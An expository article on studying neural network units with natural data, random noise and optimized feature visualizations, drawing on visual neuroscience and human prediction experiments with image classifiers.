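# Interpreting neural networks on artificial inputs and on natural data

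## The kinds of input used to study a network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program performs some task well. A network that labels photographs takes in the brightness of every pixel, passes those values through a stack of layers and outputs a score for each label. Engineers choose the task and the training examples, but nobody specifies what the layers in between should compute. Interpretability research tries to find out, and much of it uses a method borrowed from neuroscience. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat different images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a particular angle. Interpretability researchers similarly give a network an input and record which parts of it respond.

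Researchers study how a *unit* of the network responds to an input. A unit may be a single neuron, a channel (one pattern detector repeated at every position of an image) or a direction (a fixed weighted combination of the neurons in a layer). For each input, a unit outputs a number called its *activation*. The word also refers to the whole list of these numbers across a layer. If a unit's activation is high for photographs of dogs and low for everything else a researcher tries, the obvious explanation is that the unit detects dogs.

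A researcher can test a network on only a tiny fraction of its possible inputs. *Characterize neuronal responses to natural movies in the mouse superior colliculus*, a study of mouse vision, calculates that a screen of ten by ten pixels with ten grey levels can show 10¹⁰⁰ different images, which is 10²⁰ times the estimated number of atoms in the universe. Any explanation of a unit therefore depends on which inputs the researcher chose. Researchers usually choose inputs that follow the *training distribution*, meaning the range of inputs in the training examples and how often each kind appears. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, dogs are much more common than television static. An input unlike anything the distribution produces is *off-distribution*.

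### Natural data and its limits

*Natural data* means photographs, text or other inputs of the kind a network receives in training or ordinary use. The standard procedure is to run a large collection of these inputs through the network, rank them by a unit's activation and look at the top few, often nine, which are called *dataset examples*. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, a study of one family of units in an image classifier, uses the training set as the collection.

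A collection of inputs also lets a researcher study those that activate a unit less strongly. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) examined one unit of the image classifier InceptionV1 in detail. Cammarata hand-sorted more than 800 images that activated the unit to different degrees. Without seeing the activations, he judged whether each image contained a curve at the angle the unit seemed to respond to. The images with the strongest activations had clear curves. Those with weaker activations often had curves that were too flat or slightly rotated, and many of the images he had marked as unrelated turned out, on closer inspection, to contain a faint curve.

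However, many of the images that excited this unit most were clocks, and someone who looked only at those could reasonably have called it a clock detector. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes the same ambiguity with a photograph of a bird on a branch, which leaves open whether the unit responds to the bird or to the branch. It adds that the collection may lack informative images, and that the top nine images may show only one of several things that excite a unit. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) reports an example found by pointing a webcam at nearby objects. The top nine images for one channel suggested a dog-face detector and contained no flowers, but the channel also responded to flowers printed on a blanket.

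An artificial input can isolate a suspected cause from the things that usually appear with it, for example by showing a curve without a clock. It can also contain patterns that are rare in photographs, such as clear-cut curves, which are rare in ImageNet. Making one requires no dataset, which helps when studying a public network whose training data are unavailable.

### Noise, constructed and optimized inputs

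An *artificial input* is any input that someone makes for study. The simplest is a *noise input*, drawn at random, such as an image in which every pixel gets its own random brightness. Because the pixels vary independently, any pattern that the noise images exciting a cell share on average must come from the cell. Victor (2026), in *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli*, reports that this works for cells in the retina and the first visual area of the cortex, which respond to a broad range of stimuli in fairly simple ways. It misses much of what cells in later areas do, because random noise almost never produces the particular images that excite a more selective cell.

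A *constructed input* is one that a researcher writes to a template, assembles by hand or has another model generate for a test. Cammarata and colleagues drew curves by computer, varying the angle and radius in small steps, and then varied colour and filling as well. Some of these plain drawings raised the curve unit's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in a curve could move the activation by several standard deviations, which photographs had not revealed. The method tests only the researcher's guesses, so drawings of curves cannot show that a unit also responds to something nobody thought to draw.

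An *optimized input* is one found by a search, either to maximize an activation or to produce a chosen output. When the result is an image meant to show what a unit responds to, researchers call it a *feature visualization*. The search needs no prior guess about what the unit responds to. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue in *Zoom In* that the image also establishes a causal link, which photographs that activate the unit cannot, because the search put everything in the image there to raise the activation. They would still check the image against dataset examples to see how the unit behaves in practice and whether it also responds to another kind of input.

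Neuroscientists reached a similar division of labour only after a debate. Felsen and Dan (2005) argued in *A natural approach to studying vision* that natural stimuli were vital to understanding how animals see. Rust and Movshon (2005) replied in *In praise of artifice* that natural images contain so many correlations that one can rarely tell which part of an image made a cell fire. They recommended building models on artificial stimuli and testing them on natural ones. They pointed out that artificial stimuli had revealed every known refinement to the standard model of cells in the first visual area, and that no natural image had yet refuted the refined model. The second point is weaker because, by their own account, nobody could yet fit the whole model to a single cell. They also allowed that in higher visual areas, where little is known, natural images may be the only way to begin.

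### Activation maximization

The standard way of finding an optimized input is *activation maximization*. It starts from an image x of random noise. The network processes x, and the unit under study outputs its activation a(x). The computer then works out the gradient of the activation with respect to the input, ∂a/∂x, which gives for every pixel how much the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. It nudges all the pixels accordingly,

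x ← x + ε · ∂a/∂x,

where ε is a small step size, and repeats until the activation stops rising or a set number of steps has passed. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) named the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They considered searching for dataset examples needlessly narrow, because the image that most activates a unit need not be in the dataset. Their networks were small and trained on handwritten digits and 12-pixel-wide patches of photographs. After each step, they rescaled the image so that its magnitude matched the dataset average, since otherwise the activation could grow just because the pixel values did. They ran each search from nine random starts and kept the image with the highest activation. To their surprise, most starts led to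 roughly the same image. This stopped happening with patches 20 pixels wide, and they suspected that the method worked only because their data were simple.

On larger networks the bare method fails in a different way. The activation rises as it should, but the image fills with fine-grained speckle. Nguyen and colleagues show one such image that a classifier labels "bell pepper" but in which no person would recognize anything. The reasons are not fully clear, but Yosinski and colleagues offered a tentative explanation. In the first layer of their network, filters for coarse patterns had average activations about 17 times those of filters for fine patterns. Later layers may therefore need larger weights on the fine-pattern filters to use them, and those weights would magnify fine detail in the gradient.

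The remedy is a *regularizer*, a penalty or an operation that steers the search towards legible pictures. With a penalty R, the search maximizes a(x) − R(x). The history of the method up to 2017 is largely a history of regularizers:

- An L2 penalty, on the sum of the squared pixel values, holds down extreme pixels. It made faintly recognizable pictures of whole classes possible in 2013.
- Penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels (*total variation*), or blurring the image every few steps, suppresses speckle, though it also wipes out genuine edges. Yosinski and colleagues combined blurring and L2 decay with two rules that blanked out unimportant pixels, and picked their settings from 300 random combinations.
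- Shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly before each step favours patterns that survive such changes, which speckle mostly does not.
- A learned prior replaces the pixels with the input to a second network trained to produce realistic images. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, obtained pictures this way that look almost real.

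*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) combined these methods. Its procedure ran for 2,560 steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to five degrees. It searched over spatial frequencies instead of single pixels, which by itself reduced the speckle. The paper also added a term that makes several pictures of the same unit differ from one another. For one unit, a single picture had suggested the tops of dogs' heads. The more varied set, which included some pictures without eyes, suggested fur, and the dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, including a spoon with a furlike texture.

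They also placed all these methods on one scale, according to how strongly each regularizes the search. With no regularizer, the search finds speckle that excites the unit but resembles nothing real. With a very strong one, it is much like looking through the dataset again, including its misleading correlations. Researchers have to choose a point in between, and the gradient doesn't determine which. On this ground, Offert (2017) objected in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* that regularizing is already interpreting, because it forces whatever the unit computes into the terms of natural images. That seems right, though it is more a reason to report the regularizer along with the picture than to give up pictures.

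*SALVE* (2025) still uses the basic recipe, starting from noise and applying an L2 penalty, total variation and random transformations. It visualizes the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate model that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) moves towards the natural end of the scale. It tilts the distribution of natural images, p(x), towards images that excite a feature, by weighting each image in proportion to p(x) · exp(β·a(x)), where a(x) is the feature's activation and β sets the strength of the tilt. A diffusion model, the kind of program behind many image generators, then draws samples from the tilted distribution. In a test on 100 features from DINOv3, a recent vision model, raters scored how clearly each set of pictures conveyed a shared idea, from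 1 to 4. The human raters gave the new method 2.92 on average and a modern form of activation maximization 1.92. These scores measure whether people see a clear theme, not whether that theme drives the unit in ordinary use.

### One unit, two readings

A unit small enough to work out by hand shows why the choice of input matters so much. Let it take two numbers and output

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) + 10 · ReLU(x2 − 3),

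where ReLU, a standard component of networks, leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose that in natural data x1 lies between 0 and 1, and x2 between −1 and 1. Then x2 − 3 is always negative, the second term is always zero, and the output simply equals x1. The top dataset example has x1 = 1 and scores 1. Anyone who studied the unit on natural data would say that it detects x1, and no amount of further natural data would change their mind.

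A search over values from 0 to 5 on both axes finds that the best input is (5, 5), which scores 5 + 10 · 2 = 25. Of that score, 20 comes from x2, which suggests that the unit mainly detects large values of x2. Both interpretations are correct for the inputs they are based on, and noise could support either one, depending on how widely it is spread.

The result also depends on the starting point and the regularizer. Wherever x2 is below 3, the gradient with respect to x2 is zero, so a climb that begins at (0.5, 0.5) ends at (5, 0.5) with a score of 5 and never reaches the larger term. If starting points are drawn uniformly from the square, two in five begin above x2 = 3 and reach the top. With nine starts, the number Erhan and colleagues used, all would miss it about one time in a hundred. A regularizer can change which input is best. With an L2 penalty of λ(x1² + x2²), moving x2 from 0 to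 5 raises the score by 20 and the penalty by 25λ, so the best input has x2 = 5 for λ below 0.8. For λ above 0.8 it has x2 = 0, and the picture shows only x1. If its model of natural data were exact, the method of Zhou and colleagues would show only x1 at any strength, because it gives zero weight to an input that never occurs in natural data, however much that input excites the unit. They acknowledge that a prior drawn from natural images may miss unnatural evidence that matters to the model.

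Which reading is right therefore depends on what the explanation is for. One purpose is to predict the unit's responses to natural data. "Detects x1" does this perfectly here, while "detects large x2" predicts that the unit will not respond to any natural input, which is wrong for nearly all of them.

Another question is whether an explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it describes the computation the network performs on the inputs being studied. The unit's response of 25 comes mostly from a term that contributes nothing on natural data, so explaining that response doesn't explain how the unit handles an ordinary input. There is evidence that visualizations of real networks can mislead in this way. Good prediction does not guarantee a faithful explanation. If every curve in a dataset belonged to a clock, "detects clocks" would predict each response of the curve unit and still be wrong about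 what the unit computes.

The optimized reading is more useful for anticipating behaviour on new inputs. If x2 reaches 4, the second term adds 10 to the output, which is ten times the highest activation in the natural data. Someone who knew only that the unit detects x1 would have no reason to expect this. How much this matters depends on whether such an input ever occurs, either because the world changes or because someone searches for it.

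## Mapping a network's responses with random noise

To map a unit with noise, a researcher feeds the network many random images, records the unit's activation for each, and averages the images, weighting each one by its activation. A pixel that doesn't affect the unit is bright as often as it is dark in the images that excite the unit, so it averages to grey. Pixels that raise the activation when they are bright come out bright, and those that lower it come out dark. Neuroscientists call this *reverse correlation* and use it to map a nerve cell's *receptive field*, which is the amount by which light at each point raises or lowers the cell's response.

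### The spike-triggered average

The weighted average is

STA = Σ a(x) · x / Σ a(x),

where both sums run over all the noise inputs x. The name *spike-triggered average* comes from nerve cells, for which a(x) is the number of electrical pulses, or spikes, that follow the stimulus.

The average recovers a unit's weights if the unit has a simple form. Suppose a(x) = f(g · x), so the unit multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum g · x through some function f, such as ReLU. Neuroscientists call this a *linear–nonlinear model* and the list of weights g a filter. *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions* (Lesica, Ishii and colleagues, 2008) gives the conditions under which the average points in the direction of g. The inputs must average to zero, and their distribution must be *spherically symmetric*,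 which means that all inputs of the same magnitude are equally likely.

This holds because any input is the sum of a part along g and a part at right angles to it. Flipping the sign of the right-angled part changes neither the input's magnitude nor the sum g · x, so the flipped input is just as likely as the original and excites the unit just as much. When many inputs are averaged, the right-angled parts cancel and leave a multiple of g. That multiple is zero for a unit that responds equally to a pattern and to its negative, however selective the unit is, so researchers have to look at the variance of the inputs that excite it instead.

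Gaussian white noise, in which every pixel gets an independent value from the same bell curve, is spherically symmetric. Natural images are not, because their pixels are correlated. Suppose a unit's activation is x1, and x2 has the same variance as x1 and a correlation of 0.8 with it. Averaging the inputs, each weighted by the activation it produces, then gives x2 a weight 0.8 times that of x1, although x2 has no effect on the unit. A statistical correction can divide out such correlations, but this isn't always enough. Lesica and colleagues simulated a cell with two weights, 0.3 and −0.15. They recovered the weights using white noise, but inputs from a lopsided distribution gave the wrong answer even though they were uncorrelated. To correct the error, the researchers had to weight each input by how rare it was among inputs of the same magnitude, which becomes harder as the number of pixels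 grows.

For Gaussian noise, the average also has a meaning when the unit does not fit the simple form. Write E for the average over noise inputs, σ for the standard deviation of each pixel and p(x) for the probability density of the noise. The slope of a Gaussian density is ∂p/∂x = −x · p(x)/σ², so x · p(x) equals −σ² · ∂p/∂x. Putting this into the integral for E[a(x) · x] and integrating by parts moves the derivative from p to a:

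E[a(x) · x] = σ² · E[∂a/∂x].

The response-weighted average equals the average gradient multiplied by the noise variance σ². The STA also divides by the mean activation, which changes its scale but not its direction. Activation maximization follows the gradient uphill from one image to the next, whereas reverse correlation averages the gradient over many noise images.

### How the noise level can reverse an explanation

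The average gradient depends on where the cloud lies and how far it spreads. The small unit introduced earlier,

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) + 10 · ReLU(x2 − 3),

makes this easy to calculate. Its gradient with respect to x1 is 1 when x1 is positive and 0 otherwise. With respect to x2 it is 10 when x2 exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. For Gaussian noise centred on zero, the weights are therefore the probability that x1 is positive and ten times the probability that x2 exceeds 3.

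| Noise standard deviation | Chance that x2 exceeds 3 | Weight on x1 | Weight on x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00135 | 0.5 | 0.0135 |
| 3 | 0.159 | 0.5 | 1.59 |

At the lower noise level, the unit looks like a detector of x1, with a weight on x2 that is 37 times smaller. At the higher level, x2 has more than three times the weight of x1. The two weights are equal at a standard deviation of about 1.8. The unit is the same at both levels, and both sets of noise are symmetric. But the unit has two filters, and symmetry guarantees the right answer only for a unit with one.

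A researcher would probably miss the effect of x2 at the lower noise level. Only about one input in 740 has x2 above 3, and it would take more than ten thousand inputs to tell a weight of 0.0135 from zero. Matching the noise to natural data makes the second term even harder to detect. If x2 is spread evenly between −1 and 1 in natural data, its standard deviation is 0.58, and noise with that standard deviation exceeds 3 about once in ten million draws. The resulting map would correctly rank x1 first for natural data, but it would halve x1's weight, because x1 is negative in half the noise inputs and never in natural data.

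Anyone reporting a noise map should also report the noise level, and preferably try several levels. If the map changes with the level, a single linear filter does not describe the unit.

### White noise and image classifiers

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied the method to image classifiers. Their main test used a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position of an image. They trained it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, until it labelled 99.2% of test digits correctly. They gave it a million white-noise images, each 28 pixels wide, and averaged the images it assigned to each digit. Each result is a spike-triggered average in which the response is 1 if the network picks the digit and 0 otherwise.

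The network labelled most of the noise as 8. Even so, the averages for the digits 0 to 7 were easy to recognize, and they began to look like digits after about 10,000 noise images. When Borji and Lin fed the averages back to the network, it classified all of them correctly except the 8, which it labelled as 2.

They also measured how much of the network's ability the averages captured. For each test digit, they multiplied the image pixel by pixel with each of the ten averages, added up the products and chose the digit with the highest total. This was right 25.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The same procedure with the average training image of each digit scored 63.1%, though computing those images requires labelled data.

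Their comparison with logistic regression, a much simpler classifier with one set of weights per digit, suggests that a map's resemblance to a digit is a poor guide to how much information it contains. The noise averages for logistic regression did not look like digits at all, yet they classified 47.6% of the test digits correctly. Logistic regression's weights are known, so the method can be checked against them. Used in the same way, the weights scored 83.8%, so a million noise images had recovered only part of the information in the weights.

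Borji and Lin suggested that the convolutional network's legible averages might mean that such networks extract features as human vision does. This is hard to accept because the averages from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, did not resemble the classes either. Those averages still classified 23.7% of the test photographs correctly. Borji and Lin tentatively attributed the illegible pictures to objects in photographs being less neatly aligned than digits.

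Digits may be an unusually easy case for another reason. *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (2022), a theoretical analysis of how networks transform the statistics of their inputs, found that classification of MNIST depends largely on means and covariances. Researchers can give Gaussian noise any mean and covariance, so noise matched to the digits could carry much of the information the network uses, but it cannot reproduce the further regularities that make up edges and contours in photographs.

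White noise rarely contains anything like an object, so Borji and Lin added structure by building noise images from random mixtures of 250 patterns that accounted for most of the variation in the training images. With a million such images, accuracy on MNIST rose from 25.8% to 35.5%, but a similar change lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 23.7% to 21.7%. Using structured noise also loses part of the method's original advantage, because it brings back some of the correlations of natural data.

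The method barely worked on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Borji and Lin gave several ready-made classifiers a million structured noise images. ResNet152 gave the best result, and its noise averages classified 0.18% of the validation photographs correctly, against 0.1% for guessing. It assigned no noise images to 564 classes, so those classes had no average. GoogLeNet put every noise image into a single class. The noise images were 32 pixels wide and the classifiers were trained on images 224 pixels wide, which may account for some of the failure. Borji and Lin expected more samples to help, but more selective class detectors need more samples, and the ImageNet results give little reason to think that a million is close to enough.

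### Noise and natural scenes in the visual cortex

Neuroscientists have directly measured how much an explanation depends on the input by fitting one model to a cell's responses to noise and another to the same cell's responses to natural scenes. Almasi, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *How Stimulus Statistics Affect The Receptive Fields of V1 Cells*, recorded from the primary visual cortex of anaesthetized cats while alternating blocks of Gaussian white noise with blocks of natural scenes of the same overall contrast. Their model allowed each cell several filters, each with its own response curve, and they chose the number of filters for each cell using held-out data.

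Natural scenes revealed about twice as many filters as noise did. The model needed more filters for natural scenes in 78% of cells and more for noise in 8%. The noise maps were mostly correct but incomplete, since for 90% of cells the patterns the noise model was sensitive to lay within the range of those found with natural scenes. Cells also fired 78% more on average to natural scenes, which gave the fitting procedure more data, but this does not explain the result. When Almasi and colleagues equalized the number of spikes in 32 cells, 83% of them still had more filters with natural scenes.

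One possible explanation is that noise never drives the extra filters strongly enough for them to show up, as with the second term of the toy unit. Natural scenes contain edges that closely match a cell's filters and drive them much harder than noise can. For one typical filter, the output ranged over 5.9 units with natural scenes and 1.7 with noise, even though the images had the same overall contrast. The same group had favoured an explanation of this kind in an abstract for the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020), which reported that controlling for these differences in contrast accounted for the extra filters.

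In the full paper, Almasi and colleagues concluded that the cells themselves change, and suggested that they adapt to the kind of image they are receiving. Adding the extra filters to the noise model never improved its predictions of new responses to noise. In 52 of 53 cells, the same low output from a shared filter produced a stronger response during noise than during natural scenes. However, they could not rule out that other parts of a natural scene suppress the response, which could produce the same pattern even if the cells never changed.

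Sharpee, Sugihara and colleagues (2006) had faced the same ambiguity in *Adaptive Filtering Enhances Information Transmission in Visual Cortex*. They pointed out that even if a cell never changes, the best simple model of it can differ between two sets of stimuli, just as the best straight-line approximation to a curve depends on which part of the curve one fits. To distinguish this effect from a real change in the cell, they measured how responses changed over time after the stimulus switched. The change took from 40 seconds to many minutes, which points to adaptation.

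Their study also shows that the fitting method can easily exaggerate the difference between filters found with noise and with natural scenes. They estimated filters for 40 cells from natural scenes in two ways, with a spike-triggered average corrected for correlations and with a search for the filter that carries the most information about the response. The search does not assume Gaussian inputs, and in all 40 cells it gave a filter closer to the one found with noise than the corrected average did. The remaining differences were statistically significant in every cell but fairly specific. The preferred angle did not shift systematically, but sensitivity to coarse patterns was lower with natural scenes, in which slow-changing coarse patterns are more common.

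Only part of this evidence applies to artificial networks. An ordinary image classifier cannot adapt over minutes, because its weights are fixed once training ends and earlier images don't affect its response to later ones. If its noise map differs from its natural map, and the fitting method is sound, the same function must be behaving differently on the two kinds of input. Some networks rescale their activations according to the current input, which could produce something like the suppression that Almasi and colleagues could not exclude.

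### Predicting responses to natural scenes in the retina

In the retina, models fitted to noise predict responses to natural scenes better than the cortical results might suggest. In *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied 172 ganglion cells, the retina's output cells, from two marmoset retinas. Each cell responded to white noise and to a naturalistic movie with simulated eye movements. The cells fell into four groups by type and by whether they respond to light switching on or off.

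The receptive field of a typical ganglion cell has a centre and a *surround*, a ring in which light has the opposite effect. In all four groups, the surround was stronger in the models fitted to movies than in those fitted to noise. The centre also grew in the OFF midget cells but not significantly in the other groups.

To test whether the receptive fields transferred, the researchers kept the spatial filter fitted to one kind of stimulus unchanged and refitted the rest of the model, which describes timing and the final response curve, to the other kind. They then compared this model's predictions with those of a model fitted entirely to the second kind. The table gives the loss in correlation between predicted and recorded responses.

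| Cell group | Noise filter tested on movies | Movie filter tested on noise |
|---|---|---|
| OFF midget | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| OFF parasol | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| ON parasol | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Large OFF | 0.02 | 0.14 |

For comparison, models fitted and tested on movies reached average correlations between 0.48 and 0.83. The losses from using a noise filter on movies are small, and in three of the four groups they are much smaller than the losses from using a movie filter on noise. Because the researchers refitted part of each model, this tests only the spatial filter, and a noise model used without refitting might do worse.

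The asymmetry could mean that noise constrains the filter more tightly than movies do. Vystrčilová and colleagues doubt that this fully explains it, since the noise filters largely lacked a surround, which ganglion cells are known to have. They also warn that the small losses don't show that the receptive fields are nearly identical. Most of the variation in a movie is in coarse patterns, which are easy to predict, while the filters differed more in fine detail. A model can therefore perform well on natural data and still miss part of what the cell computes.

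In the cortex, the transfer seems to go the other way, from natural images to artificial stimuli. Vargha Talebi and Curtis Baker mapped cells in the cat's second visual area with natural images, white noise and flashed bars, then tested each model on the other stimuli. *Natural vs. synthetic stimuli for estimating receptive fields* (2012), a researcher's summary of their paper, reports that the models fitted to natural images generalized best. This fits Victor's observation that noise becomes less informative in later visual areas, where cells are more selective.

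A poor prediction can also come from the model fitted to the noise. Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2024), in *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, tested two models on ganglion cells' responses to flashed natural images. One was a linear–nonlinear model fitted to white noise, and the other divided the receptive field into small subunits, applied a nonlinear function to each and summed the results. The subunit model predicted the responses better for most cell types in both marmosets and mice. It had been fitted to flashed patterns of stripes, which are artificial but drive these cells strongly. Because the models differed in both their structure and the stimulus used to fit them, the comparison doesn't separate their effects, but it does show that a model fitted to artificial inputs can predict responses to natural ones well.

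Mapping each cell separately with white noise would also have missed redundancy between cells. Neighbouring cells of the same type carried little duplicate information under white noise, but under natural video more than 20% of the information from single cells could be redundant in nearby pairs of parasol cells.

### What noise isolates well

Despite these failures, neuroscientists still routinely begin with noise. In *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, Sridhar, Vystrčilová and colleagues (2026) studied how marmoset ganglion cells respond to natural movies, but they used white noise to find each cell's receptive field and timing. They needed the receptive fields to tell which part of a movie frame each cell was responding to. They also used the receptive fields and timing, along with the rhythm of each cell's spikes, to sort the cells into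 types.

Noise also separates properties that tend to occur together in natural scenes. Sridhar and colleagues asked whether a cell's response depends only on the average brightness in its receptive field or also on the contrast within it. Their white noise covered combinations of the two fairly evenly around a central point, while the movie consisted mostly of low-contrast scenes and covered only a narrow range of brightness at high contrast. Adding contrast to the linear–nonlinear model improved its predictions for both kinds of stimulus, by an amount that depended on the cell type. However, noise understated the contrast sensitivity of ON parasol cells, which was about as high as that of the most sensitive group with movies but noticeably lower with noise.

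The method's practical advantages are larger in artificial networks. One set of noise images can map every unit at once, whereas activation maximization needs a new search for each unit. The method needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on a classifier whose weights are secret. A researcher can also add the noise to natural images. Borji and Lin did this with a network that distinguished the digit 1 from the digit 7, using about ten million trials. The map from pure noise was fainter than the map from images that were 30% digit and 70% noise, but the two looked alike. At least for that simple task, pure noise and noisy digits supported the same explanation of the network.

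## Whether people predict a unit's responses better from optimized or natural images

A receptive field fitted to noise is a set of numbers, so a computer can use it to predict a cell's response to a movie and then check the prediction. A feature visualization is a picture, so someone has to look at it and form an idea of what the unit detects before predicting anything from it, and two people may form different ideas. To find out how well such pictures work as explanations, researchers in Tübingen showed participants images that excite a unit and asked which of two new images would also excite it. Interpretability researchers call this kind of test *forward simulation*. Its questions have right answers, unlike a request to rate how clear a picture looks.

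### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first experiment of this kind on units inside a network rather than on its final decisions. The experiment used InceptionV1, the classifier in which Cammarata and colleagues had studied curves, and treated each channel, averaged over all positions in the image, as one unit. Participants saw nine reference images on one side of the screen that excited the unit strongly, and nine on the other side that excited it very little. Between them were two ImageNet photographs, the *query images*, one from near the top of the unit's range and one from the very bottom. Participants had to pick which query image excited the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time.

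The reference images were either dataset examples or feature visualizations made with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, and a control condition had no reference images. Ten people who knew convolutional networks completed all three conditions for 45 units. The researchers drew 36 units at random from across the network and picked the other nine because they looked easy to interpret. They alternated the order of the conditions between participants and checked attention with occasional trials in which a query image was a copy of a reference image.

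Participants chose correctly in 82 ± 4% of trials with optimized images and 92 ± 2% with natural ones (margins are two standard errors). Without reference images they were close to chance. They were also more confident with natural images and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. If people guess whenever they don't recognize the answer, an accuracy of *a* means they recognized it in 2*a* − 1 of the trials, or 64% for optimized images and 84% for natural ones. The optimized images therefore helped, but less than the natural ones, which Borowski and colleagues had included as a simple baseline.

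One possible reason is that nine photographs are more varied than nine visualizations. A second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 other units, included a condition in which participants saw only one reference image, which strongly activated the unit. Accuracy was 73 ± 4% with a photograph and 64 ± 5% with a visualization, so natural images helped more even one at a time. With nine images of each kind, accuracy was 91 ± 3% and 72 ± 4%. The extra images added 18 points for photographs but only 8 for visualizations. The experiment did not test why, but perhaps photographs that excite the same unit differ in many other ways, so each one helps participants rule out some wrong guesses, whereas visualizations from the same search share the look that the regularizer gives them.

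Neither expertise nor choosing units that looked easy to interpret made a significant difference. The second finding is evidence against the common suspicion that published visualizations look informative only because researchers select the best ones.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Advocates of feature visualization could reply that the method is mainly meant to isolate what causes a response, not to help people recognize similar photographs. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether it does this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, using a counterfactual task, which is about what would happen if something in the image were different.

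Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a unit of InceptionV1. Each copy had a square patch covering part of it, 40% as wide as the image and filled with the average colour of the pixels it covered. In one copy the patch was where it reduced the unit's activation most, and in the other it was where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to say which copy excited the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to dogs' eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

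Each of five groups of 50 online participants saw a different kind of reference image, for 18 units in all:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 67 ± 4% |
| Dataset examples, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% to 67% |
| None | 60 ± 3% |

Only the group without reference images differed significantly from the others. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored at most six points higher than the online participants.

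Participants who saw feature visualizations scored seven points higher than participants without reference images, but only about four points higher than simple rules that use no information about the unit. Among the rules Zimmermann and colleagues tried, choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered was right 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy whose patch hid the less varied area.

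The study also repeated the earlier experiment online with 260 people, using nine of the original 45 units. Accuracy was 84 ± 3% with natural reference images and 65 ± 3% with optimized ones. The 19-point advantage of natural images in the original task therefore disappeared in the counterfactual task, probably because both copies in the counterfactual task show the same scene. In the original task, a participant who sees birds on branches among the reference images can choose the query image with a branch in it, whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. The correlations that make dataset examples ambiguous help in that task because they also hold in the query images, but they don't help participants decide which part of a single photograph matters.

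The counterfactual task was hard for everyone, with accuracy close to chance for most units, so there was little room for one kind of image to do better than another. A large square patch often covers several possible causes. Participants did better when the two copies' activations differed more, so some errors probably came from questions where the difference was small. The results don't support the claim that visualizations are better at revealing causes, but a more precise intervention might still show an advantage.

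### More networks and less extreme photographs

Both experiments used one network, for which researchers had spent years refining feature visualization. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the original task with nine networks. They ranged in size from InceptionV1 (called GoogLeNet in the paper), with 6.8 million weights, to a network with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those passed the quality checks.

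With natural reference images, people's accuracy was around 80% for every network, and no network scored higher than GoogLeNet. Larger networks and larger training sets did not improve it. People also predicted responses more accurately from natural images than from optimized ones in all seven networks where the researchers compared the two. The researchers left the two vision transformers, a newer type of network, out of this comparison because they found no sound way to make optimized images for them.

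Poor tuning of the visualizations is unlikely to explain this gap. The researchers adjusted the settings separately for each unit and required the resulting images to excite it at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset, yet these images still helped people less than natural images did. Visualizations worked noticeably better in a network trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. Such training makes optimization less likely to produce speckle, but natural images still worked far better in that network.

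People were also worse at judging when they had understood a visualization. With natural reference images, confident answers were correct more often than unconfident ones in almost every network, but with visualizations this held for at most two. This matters because a researcher interpreting an unfamiliar unit has no feedback and must rely on their own confidence.

So far, the query images had been among the most extreme in the dataset. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder by taking query images from the 99th percentile of activations, which still excite the unit more than 99% of photographs do. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural reference images and fell almost to chance with optimized ones. With query images from the 95th percentile, accuracy with natural references fell further, and the researchers did not test optimized references.

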